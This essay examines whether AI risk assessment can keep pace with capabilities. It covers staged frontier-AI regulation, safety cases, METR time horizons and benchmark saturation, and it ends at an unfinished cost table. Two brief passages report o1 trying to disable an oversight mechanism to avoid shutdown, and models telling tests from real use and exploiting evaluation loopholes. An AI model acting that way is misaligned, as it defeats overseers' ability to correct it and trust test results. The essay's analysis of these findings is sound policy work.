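# Can the science of AI risk assessment keep pace with AI capabilities?

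## The case for waiting until risk assessment matures

AI risk assessment means finding out what harm an AI model could do and whether its safeguards are good enough. Developers do this before they release a model, and outside researchers and government institutes do some of it when they can get access. Because the methods are young, lawmakers who want to regulate the most capable models can either demand proof of safety now, when nobody is sure what would count as proof, or wait until the methods improve. Many proposals take a staged approach, which would at first require developers only to disclose how they test and protect their models, and would add stricter duties as the methods mature. Whether this approach makes sense depends a good deal on whether the methods will mature in time.

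### The terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Examples for March 2025 in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, include OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both since displaced by newer models. Laws need a more stable definition. According to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, by Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

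An evaluation is any structured test or study of what a model can do, tends to do, or could help people do. In one evaluation, testers led OpenAI's o1 to believe that they were monitoring it and that acting on its goal would lead to a shutdown, and it tried to disable the oversight mechanism 5% of the time. A benchmark is a narrower kind of test, with a fixed set of scored tasks for comparing models. One example is the virology test on which o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists.

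Developers use such results to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger safeguards. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, cites a Google DeepMind threshold that a model reaches when it can fully automate opportunistic cyberattacks on organisations with weak security. Developers set out their thresholds, tests and planned safeguards in documents called safety frameworks.

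A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear and rail regulators already require one before they grant a licence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one for a large model that anyone with a free account can use. The developer has to show that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. The developer argues that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried, and supports this by listing the relevant dangerous abilities and citing test results showing that the model lacks each of them. The case allows for about a year of gains from better prompting and surrounding software, and for some further training. Once the model improves beyond that margin, the case expires and the developer must write a new one.

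Buhl and colleagues understandably do not vouch for the soundness of their sketch. Test results do not include a figure like a one-in-ten-million chance that a model will kill a thousand people. Someone has to infer that figure from the model's failure on the tests, and the inference is only as good as the science behind them.

### The argument, and the laws that fit its first stage

Set out in full, the argument for the staged approach has four premises:

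1. Strict duties, such as a mandatory safety case, fail or do harm if no method can tell a safe model from an unsafe one.
2. Today's methods cannot reliably do so for frontier models.
3. With time, and with the data that disclosure yields, they will become able to.
4. They will get there before the harms in question become likely.

So lawmakers should begin with disclosure and tighten later.

This case is a reconstruction, and the people whose work supports parts of it disagree with one another. Its first step is mandated transparency, which John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. Legislators have taken a similar approach. In California, SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and, according to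 the law firm Davis Polk, New York's RAISE Act will do the same from 1 January 2027. The European Union's code of practice, a voluntary way to comply with its AI Act, commits signatories to write a framework and give it to the EU's AI Office.

SB 53, a disclosure law, lets developers decide which tests to run and how safe is safe enough. A developer explains why it thinks its safeguards are adequate, and faces fines of up to $1 million per violation if it misleads the public or fails to report. From 2027 a state agency must report each year on whether the definitions of "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" need updating, but the statute does not schedule a second stage, and a duty to prove safety would take a new law.

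### Why strict duties might backfire

Premise 1 is easiest to see from the position of the official who reviews safety cases. The reviewer presumes that a system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. If no available test separates safe models from unsafe ones, a reviewer who holds to that presumption will reject every model, including harmless ones, and the duty to make a safety case becomes a ban. A more lenient reviewer will accept weak evidence and eventually approve a dangerous model. Critics in older industries have said for years that safety cases give this kind of false assurance because an adequate one is so hard to write and to check, an objection that Buhl and colleagues acknowledge.

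Bad laws also tend to last. A company can revise its framework whenever it likes, but as Karnofsky points out, every change to legislation requires another political battle.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, share the worry about acting too early. They doubt that prescribing specific safety practices now would reduce risk to an acceptable level without also curtailing good uses of the technology. But they would start with binding principles, such as a requirement that developers reduce risk to an acceptable level, rather than with disclosure. Regulators and independent experts would closely monitor each company's compliance. They suggest that some officials might work permanently in developers' offices, and that developers might have to submit a safety case before deploying each new frontier system. As good practice emerges and regulators gain expertise,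 more specific rules would replace the principles. This shift from general to specific requirements is easy to confuse with the staged approach's shift from light to strict ones.

So Schuett and colleagues are open to imposing from the start the duty that premise 1 warns against. They argue that judging whether a company's practices are adequate is much easier than writing the practices down in advance. That seems right, but only up to a point. A competent reviewer can spot a bad argument, such as one that rests on a test far easier than the real task, without being able to certify a good one. But a reviewer who sees no flaw in a case and can't check whether its conclusion is true must again choose between a ban and a guess.

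Premise 1 also contains a value judgement. Turning down every model is a harm only if the benefits of releasing them outweigh the risk. Some people want every model turned down, and would delay AI development until risk management can give high assurance.

Premise 2 is less contentious, at least among these authors. Bommasani and colleagues call current evaluation techniques "nascent and ad hoc". Evaluators have few ways to elicit a model's full capabilities and no common standard for measuring how much it adds to a person's abilities. Schuett and colleagues write that the field is far from having a rigorous science of evaluations. Developers have conceded much the same. OpenAI labeled its first framework "Beta" and described its risk thresholds as speculative, and Anthropic presented its commitments as a best guess.

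Karnofsky explains why AI risk is hard to assess by comparing it with industries where risk assessment works. A nuclear plant's assessors concentrate on accidents that damage the reactor core and release radioactivity. A drug trial measures health indicators that the researchers chose beforehand. For just one AI risk, that a model helps somebody make a biological weapon, an assessor would want to know which parts of the work the model can speed up, by how much, for which weapons and for what sort of person. The assessor would also want to know whether the safeguards would still work if someone stole the model and retrained it. There are no past incidents to count, and nobody can test the systems that cause most concern because they do not exist yet.

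These verdicts date from 2024 and 2025, and models have changed a great deal since. If assessment has improved as much, premise 2 may be weakening; otherwise, premise 3 is doubtful.

### What disclosure is supposed to yield

The fullest case for premise 3 is in the California report. Governor Gavin Newsom requested it in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill that critics attacked for creating new liability and requiring shutdown controls. Bommasani and colleagues recommend what they call evidence-generating policy, meaning rules that produce facts on which to base later rules. Such rules could reveal much that developers were not disclosing. In a 2024 transparency index, major developers averaged 31% for openness about how they mitigate risks and 15% for openness about the effects of their models once in use.

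Under this mechanism, developers publish what they tested and found. Outside evaluators, with legal protection from the companies whose models they test, check those findings and look for what the developers missed. After release, developers and users report harms to a public body. Assessors could then compare what the tests predicted with what went wrong, which is how prediction methods usually improve. The think tank Brookings similarly describes the thinking behind SB 53 as building the information that future AI policy will need.

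Disclosure alone may be of limited help, and the report's own historical cases show why. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly stressed uncertainty, and tobacco companies confirmed in private that smoking was harmful while they paid to cast doubt on it. Companies in both industries withheld what they knew, so compulsory disclosure could have helped a great deal. Much of the equivalent knowledge about frontier models may not exist, and a developer that cannot tell whether its model is dangerous can disclose only its uncertainty. Bommasani and colleagues write that transparency from developers can be only as useful as the information developers have, and they ask for third-party assessment and incident reporting largely for that reason.

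California's law is weaker on those points. An earlier version of SB 53 required outside audits for some systems, but legislators removed the requirement. The duty to report incidents covers death, injury, catastrophic harm that has already happened, and deceptive behaviour by a model that materially raises catastrophic risk. This threshold is much higher than in earlier drafts, and Singer, a lead writer of the California report, and Phillips-Robins warn that governments may learn less as a result.

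In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law that goes further by requiring yearly independent audits (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). This supports the staged approach because it shows that legislatures do sometimes tighten their rules. But the auditors check whether a company follows its own framework, so a company could pass every year even if its thresholds are in the wrong place.

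Buhl and colleagues describe another way to sequence the duties. Regulators would require safety cases immediately, but only for information, with no power to block a release. They would scale up enforcement only if evidence emerged that future models pose serious risk. Officials would get practice in reading safety cases and developers in writing them, which is more than a published framework offers. However, if the evidence of risk comes from evaluations, poor evaluations may fail to trigger stronger enforcement.

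### Whether the methods arrive before the harms

Premise 4 concerns timing, because methods that mature after the first AI-assisted catastrophe would satisfy premise 3 but still be too late. The International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts that the California report quotes, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Measures they take early, on thin evidence, may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared if capabilities increase suddenly.

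Bommasani and colleagues do not think the dilemma justifies waiting. They endorse no particular bill, but they warn that opportunities to set policy close, and that inaction would be extremely harmful if the most pessimistic analysts are right. They compare AI with seat belts, which the United States required in new cars in 1968, nine years after Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt. They think society has only a fraction of that time to settle the rules for AI. In April 2025, between their draft and their final version, OpenAI said that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

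Karnofsky is the most pessimistic of these authors about timing. Judging by other industries, he thinks mature risk management for AI could easily take decades. He adds that it may be impossible to get well-grounded answers to questions like those about biological weapons until there are systems that clearly pose the danger. If so, premise 4 fails, and more money or effort would not fix the problem, because the evidence would not be available until the danger already existed.

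Karnofsky considers stopping AI unrealistic, but he also opposes delaying regulation until the science settles. He wants companies to publish rough commitments early, of the form "if a model can do this, then we will do that", and to revise them often, as they do with products. Governments could require safety practices with certain broad features, such as third-party audits, and leave the details to the companies, or they could set up expert institutes with limited powers. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. This could bias his proposal that companies write their own commitments, though it is harder to see how it would bias his estimate of decades. That estimate rests on an analogy with other industries, and AI could take more or less time than they did.

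Experts also disagreed about when the harms would come. In 2025 some thought that AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control were decades away, while others thought that society-wide harm could come within months. If the harms are decades away, even a science that takes twenty years to mature might arrive in time, but if they are months away, the stricter duties would come after the harm they were meant to prevent. Premises 3 and 4 are forecasts, and what follows tests them.

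## What "keeping pace" means

Whether risk assessment will catch up with AI depends on how it is behind. Evaluators can deliver results too late, or build tests that are too easy for current models. They may have no test for some danger, or a test whose scores are a poor measure of it. These problems need different remedies. More staff to run tests will bring results sooner, but won't help with a danger that nobody knows how to test for.

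### Four ways to fall behind

Assessment falls behind in time when results come after the decision they should have informed. For example, *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies that test AI models, found that the typical study waits about 180 days between submission and publication, on top of the time spent on testing. By then the developer has probably long since released the model, and may have replaced it.

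A test falls behind in range when models can do harder tasks than it contains. Early in 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) attributes the wide interval to a task set that the best models could almost complete. Producing the estimate sooner would not have made it more precise.

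Coverage concerns which risks have a test at all. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so even a perfect score would not show whether a model can talk a novice through growing a virus. Other tests cover parts of that risk, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that it remains difficult to assess how far material barriers still hold back people who want a biological or chemical weapon. Evaluators can list known gaps like this one, but not dangers nobody has thought of.

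Finally, a test can be prompt, hard enough and aimed at the right subject but still lack validity, meaning that its scores do not show how a model would perform or what harm it would do outside the test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, including the two models that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. Hong was studying usefulness, but an assessor who judges danger from benchmark scores also has to assume that those scores predict what a model would do outside the test.

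Bengio and colleagues call this last problem the "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. They write that tests often seem to overstate usefulness because they leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. Tests can also understate risk. Models have become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected.

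The evaluation gap is therefore mainly a problem of validity. Bengio and colleagues treat the slowness of evidence separately, as part of the "evidence dilemma" that governments face. An institute could solve its problems of time and range by running every test on the day developers finished a model, with tasks that were hard enough, and still face the evaluation gap.

### Measuring capability in hours of human work

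It is easy to count how many months late a test is, but measuring how far it falls short in range requires a scale that runs from weak models to strong ones. Most benchmarks cover only a short stretch of that scale. METR uses the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a given chance of success, usually 50%. METR measures task length by how long skilled people need to complete the task.

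Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The shortest, such as picking out which of four file names is a shell script, take seconds. One task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to write custom code for graphics chips to speed up a tool that simulates past trades, aiming for a thirtyfold gain.

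They then timed people with relevant skills on these tasks, in more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. For 21 tasks without timings, they used researchers' estimates.

Next, each model made about eight attempts at every task, using software that let it run commands and use tools. The researchers counted each attempt as a success or a failure. Models fail more often on longer tasks, so the researchers fitted a falling curve to each model's results:

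p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and zero into one half. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so h is the model's time horizon. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes.

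Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and fitted a straight line. A straight line on this scale means that the horizon doubles in a fixed amount of time. They estimated this doubling time at 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months (95% interval 2.1 to 4.9). At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the older rate. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week,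 according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a horizon of a week does not mean that a model works alone for a week. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it does not have a 50% chance on every week-long task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

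The doubling time is more certain than any one model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human timings. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while an error the size of the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but doesn't change the doubling time. The check could not rule out one bias that would change the doubling time, which would occur if METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people.

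A more serious doubt is whether the trend on METR's tasks carries over to other work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the horizon at 80% success with figures from inside two AI companies. The estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict, though four months of data from one company is weak evidence about a growth rate. Still, the 3.6-month doubling time is for tasks that resemble METR's, and it may be too short for messier work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* likewise found that the recent speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers.

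Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, which *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes as above what the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. The index can draw on far more tests than METR's method can, but its units are harder to interpret than hours of human work, as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out. For that reason, the arithmetic that follows uses time horizons.

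### How fast models outgrow a test

Suppose that horizons double every D months and that evaluators need L months to build a test. In that time they have to write the tasks, time people on them and make sure that the scoring works. If they pitch the hardest tasks at the level of the best models on the day they start, then by the day they finish, models have outgrown the test by a factor of

2^(L/D)

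If a test takes a year to build, the best models' time horizon grows in that time by a factor of about 10 at METR's current doubling time, or 3.3 at the older one. METR's interval for the current doubling time, 2.1 to 4.9 months, gives a range of 5.5 to 52. Suppose the best models start the year with a horizon of one working week, and the test's longest tasks also take one week. When the test is finished, the best models will have a horizon of ten weeks at the central estimate, or a year at the fast end.

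| Delay (L) | D = 7 months | D = 4.9 | D = 3.6 | D = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 5.5 | 10 | 52 |

The same calculation applies to other delays. METR needs at least one to two weeks to run its existing tasks on a new model, and horizons grow by only about a tenth in two weeks. They roughly triple in the six months or so that an academic paper waits for publication. Building new tests causes the longest delay. Twelve months is a round number, but it is not far from METR's own record. The *February 2026 progress report* (2026) covers one enlarged set of tasks, and the next set came out that November.

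Evaluators plan for this by writing mostly tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage in one to two years, according to a January 2026 METR piece by one of the time horizon paper's main authors. A test that takes a year to build and should last for another year now needs tasks about 100 times as long as the best models can handle when work begins. Starting from 40-hour tasks, that means 4,000-hour tasks, or roughly two years of one person's work. Evaluators cannot time people on a two-year task within the year allowed for building the test, so they would have to guess its length or find another way to grade its difficulty.

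A gap can be large without growing. If a field always takes twelve months to build tests for the best models available when it starts, it stays a factor of 10 behind for as long as D is 3.6 months. Its tests lengthen at the same rate as the horizons, a year later. But if D falls from 7 to 3.6 months, the same field goes from a factor of 3.3 behind to a factor of 10 behind, even though it works as fast as before. To stay at 3.3, it would have to build its tests in about six months.

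More generally, suppose that the longest task evaluators can measure reliably doubles every E months. Each year, the ratio of the models' horizon to that length changes by a factor of

2^(12/D − 12/E)

This is less than 1, and the gap narrows, only when E is smaller than D, meaning that the range of the tests doubles faster than the capability does. If D is 3.6 months, tests whose range doubled every three months would cut the ratio by more than a third each year. If their range doubled every six months, the ratio would grow about 2.5-fold each year.

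These factors describe task length, and a model with ten times the horizon is not ten times as capable in any other established sense. Nguyen and Fithian find that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has equal steps, so scores can show which of two models is better but never by how much.

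Lewis's objection is a good reason not to read much into a factor of 10, but it is a weaker objection to a gap in months. That gap is how long ago the best models were at the level where the tests now stop, and it is the same on any scale that puts models in the same order. A related measure is the assessment lag, the time between a model reaching a capability and evaluators being able to measure its risk well enough to make a decision about it. A lag in months can hold steady while the factor grows, as it does when D falls and L stays the same. Whether the lag or the factor matters more depends on what people do with the results.

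### Two imagined fields

In a first hypothetical case, a field's test results always arrive six months after developers finish training a model, and every developer waits six months before releasing one. The assessment lag never shrinks, but the field keeps pace for the purpose of release decisions because the results are available when those decisions are made. This would remain true if AI progress doubled in speed, provided that the tests still took six months.

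During the wait, at the current doubling time, the companies' newest internal models would have about three times the horizon of the newest models with test results. Someone could steal one of these untested models, or the company's staff could use it for further AI research. The arrangement would break down as soon as one developer declined to wait. While it held, its success would come from the delay, since the science of testing would not have improved.

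The second field improves every year, but more slowly than the models it measures. The range of its tests quadruples each year (E is 6 months), while horizons grow tenfold. If the two start level, the tests fall short by a factor of 2.5 after one year and 16 after three. By then the tests cover only what the best models could do more than fourteen months earlier. Annual reviews of this field would still record excellent progress, with longer tasks and better methods each time. A legislator who read only the reviews would think the science was maturing on schedule, though each year it would be further from being able to judge the newest model.

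That standard may seem unfair to the second field, because its tests only have to reach the level at which a model becomes dangerous. Suppose that a harmful project takes 1,000 hours of skilled work, about six months for one person, and that the best models can now do 40-hour projects. Models would need between four and five doublings to reach 1,000 hours, or about 17 months when D is 3.6. Evaluators who start today and need a year would have their test ready in time. At the fast end of METR's interval, models would get there in under ten months and the test would be late. Once the test exists, however, it does not become obsolete the way a general benchmark does, because a model that can carry out the project is still dangerous after it learns to do longer ones.

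This is a good point, and it makes keeping pace a much smaller task for dangers that somebody has identified and can test for. It helps less with dangers that nobody has identified, or where nobody knows how capable a model must be to be dangerous. In those cases, evaluators have little choice but to follow the best models as closely as they can.

The two cases suggest that assessment keeps pace if, for each serious risk, evaluators can tell whether a model has reached the dangerous level before somebody has to decide whether to use or release it. A field can fail this standard in any of the four senses, but the formula covers only time and range. A field could meet the condition for narrowing the gap and still have no test for the most important risk, or have tests that measure the wrong thing.

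### Why a time horizon does not measure risk

The example of the 1,000-hour project relies on the assumption that danger depends on the length of a task, which is only sometimes true. A model that loses track of a task after an hour is unlikely to carry out a month-long cyberattack by itself, and Kwa and colleagues mention dangerous, highly complex actions of this kind as a reason to track capability. But METR measures horizons mostly on ordinary technical tasks, and a model's capabilities are only part of what makes it risky.

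A model's risk can change while its horizon stays the same. If its developer adds safeguards that block most harmful requests, the risk falls. If someone then steals the model and strips out the safeguards, the risk rises above where it started. A chart of horizons would show the same point in all three situations. It would also leave out whether the model tends to deceive its users and whether anyone with harmful intentions has access to it.

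The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight than on software tasks. A long horizon in programming is therefore weak evidence about laboratory work or persuasion, where the dangerous level could be much higher or lower.

Even the 50% success rate has no special connection with harm. A criminal who can try the same attack on thousands of companies may only need a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts, but a plan that allows only one attempt needs a far more reliable model. When a person works with a model, they can also take over the steps it gets wrong, so the length of task the model can finish alone may be a poor measure of how much it helps them cause harm.

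## How benchmarks stop measuring

A benchmark can only measure a model that fails some of its tasks. The formula linking success to task length shows why. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks that each take a skilled person one hour. With β set to 1 and base-2 logarithms, models with increasingly long time horizons would on average score as follows.

| Model's time horizon | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours | 32 hours |
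|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98.2% | 99.3% |

The first doubling adds 23 points and the last adds about one. Near the top, luck alone moves a score on 100 tasks by more than a point, so nobody could reliably tell the 16-hour model from the 32-hour one.

A model's score can also be used to estimate its horizon. A model that gets 50 tasks right probably has a horizon between 45 and 80 minutes, while one that gets 99 right could have a horizon anywhere from 7 hours to about 300. Most of the uncertainty is on the upper side, because the results of a model that almost never fails don't show where it would start to fail.

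A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high on it that it no longer separates them or bounds what they can do. Customers choosing between models mostly care about separating them, but a developer making a safety case has more need of the bound, because it has to show what a model cannot do. Scores also bunch together at the bottom of a test that is too hard. That test is useless for ranking models, but a developer can use it in a safety case because it shows something that none of them can do.

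The highest meaningful score on a benchmark can be lower than 100%. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 2020, has errors in about 6.5% of its questions, so a model can hardly score above 93% by answering correctly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that MMLU scores rose from GPT-3's 43.9% in 2020 to GPT-4's 86.4% by 2023. Frontier models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and AI companies have stopped reporting the results.

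### How many benchmarks have saturated

The most careful count comes from Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They drew mainly on the reports that developers publish with their models, and settled on 60 text-based benchmarks with reasonably current results. For each one they compared the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth best's, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

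SE is the standard error of the difference, roughly how far apart two equally good models might score by chance. The saturation index S is close to 1 when the gap between the top models is small compared with SE, and close to 0 when it is large. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or more high and 0.9 or more very high. By that standard, 29 of the 60 benchmarks have high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

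The total of 29 depends a good deal on how one calculates chance. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the sample, Akhtar and colleagues treat each test as if it had only the square root of its real number of questions. Suppose a test has 400 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth best scores 88%. Treated as a 20-question test, its index is 0.96. With all 400 questions counted, its index is 0.44, which they would call moderate. When they used the full counts on their own data, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but fewer than one in five stayed in the same band. Counting more questions can only lower the index, so the total would have been smaller.

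The index also measures how closely scores bunch together, not how high they are. If the top five models all scored about 40% on that 400-question test, it would count as more saturated than if they all scored about 90%. Akhtar and colleagues recognise this and call the low-scoring case stagnation, which a better generation of models may end. A stagnant test still works well for ruling out a dangerous ability.

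*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2026) uses a cruder definition with the opposite weakness. It counts a benchmark as saturated once a model scores at least 80%, even if other models' scores vary widely. At least one company's models had reached that score on 27 of the 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had used. Both definitions put the saturated share at about half, which is mildly reassuring because they are so different, but a model that scores 80% still fails a fifth of the test.

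Benchmark age is only weakly linked to saturation. The share with a high saturation index is 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, a difference that could easily be chance. The 42.9% is the more worrying figure for anyone who plans to rely on a new test. In a regression that accounts for other features, however, age and the number of questions are the most consistent predictors of saturation, though the number of questions predicts it partly because it is used to calculate the index. The sample may hide some of the effect of age, because a benchmark that everyone abandoned after it saturated would have had no current results and so would have been excluded.

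Some popular remedies did not obviously help. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to draw a conclusion. Benchmarks assembled by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

### A model of benchmark decay

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, turn this process into a simple economic model. They write a model's score s as

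s = q + ξ + ε/B

where q is its true quality, which nobody observes directly. The term ξ is a systematic error, for example from a model having seen the questions in training, and ε is random noise. B is the benchmark's validity, by which they mean how well its questions discriminate among frontier models. If B halves, the noise in the scores doubles.

Validity is a sum over the benchmark's questions:

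B = Σ ω × φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Each question has a weight ω, a difficulty θ and a degree of exposure z, which runs from 0 for a question that developers and models have never seen to 1 for one that is entirely familiar. The best models have capability c. The function φ peaks where difficulty equals capability and falls on both sides. As c rises and the questions stay the same, the easy ones stop contributing first, and the remaining signal comes from the hardest questions until models master those too.

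To restore B, someone has to write questions with θ close to the new, higher c. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises faster than its difficulty, because fewer and fewer experts can write one that the best models fail. They also assume that whoever pays for a benchmark gets only part of the benefit, since everybody can use the scores. Under these assumptions, private builders spend less on upkeep than would be best for society.

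The model assumes that costs rise, so it can't be evidence that they do. The supporting data, from a platform called micro1, concern the premium that people with scarce expert judgement can charge. These data make the assumption plausible but don't show how fast costs rise. Expert-written tests also lasted longer in Akhtar and colleagues' sample, which is consistent with the assumption.

The model also undervalues some questions that matter for risk assessment. It assigns almost no value to a question far above the frontier, because every AI system fails it and the question can't be used to rank them. But a developer who has to show that a system lacks an ability needs such questions. For this purpose, a benchmark is most useful when it is new and becomes less useful over time, whereas a benchmark for ranking systems improves for a while before it gets worse.

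### ARC-AGI-3, from 1% to 100%

ARC-AGI-3 was saturated within eight months. It is a set of small games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, and *ARC-AGI-3*, the accompanying paper, reported that people could solve every game while frontier models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. ARC Prize verified the result, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The previous version, ARC-AGI-2, lasted longer. In May 2025 o3 scored 3% on it, and eighteen months later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%.

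The perfect score came from a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to another of Mowshowitz's reviews. So ARC-AGI-3 can still rank models if everyone uses the standard setup. But an assessor who wants to know the most a model could do has to use the higher score, because a determined user can adapt the setup too. Since that score is already perfect, the test can't measure further improvement for this purpose.

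Cybersecurity benchmarks are also reaching their maximum scores. OpenAI's launch page for an earlier model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 100% on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The ExploitBench result has more direct consequences than the other two because safety frameworks set thresholds for cyberattacks. It is strong evidence that the model can do the benchmark's tasks, but it doesn't show how far the model's abilities extend beyond them.

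### METR's tasks run out

METR's suite saturates less obviously, because METR reports a time horizon, which doesn't level off at a maximum as a percentage does. When a model solves the longest tasks, the upper limit of its horizon becomes impossible to determine, as with the score of 99 in the imaginary benchmark.

The tasks behind METR's original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, as METR acknowledged in its February 2026 report. METR had already released a larger suite with *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) on 29 January, but within about three weeks that suite had begun to run short of hard tasks too. On 20 February METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with the 12-hour estimate and its very wide interval. The suite had 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

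Few hard tasks were left, so each one had a large effect on the estimate. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6, then 14.5 hours, to something like eight or 20 hours.

In May, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR stopped giving precise figures in this range and added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It maintained that the suite could still detect a model much more capable than the best public ones. That would be a useful warning, but it would not show how much more capable the model was.

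The much longer tasks arrived in November, so for about six months the best-known measure of AI progress could show little more about the strongest models than that they were past its limit. Kinniment and colleagues write in the title of the November update that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", even with the new tasks.

Replacing tasks can also make old scores hard to compare with new ones. For the January suite, METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had previously measured. Some of the rest were no longer available, and others needed different software to run. The new estimates mostly fell within the old intervals, so the trend held. Each further replacement will require enough old models that can still be tested.

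### What a harder test costs

Suppose evaluators want 50 new tasks of 32 hours each and time two people on each one. That would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, more than the 2,529 hours that Kwa and colleagues needed for their entire original suite. Lee reports that METR pays at least $50 an hour, so the work would cost at least $160,000. Experienced specialists may well cost more, and the right-hand column of the table assumes $200 to $350 an hour.

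| Length of each task | Hours of work | At $50 an hour | At $200–350 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
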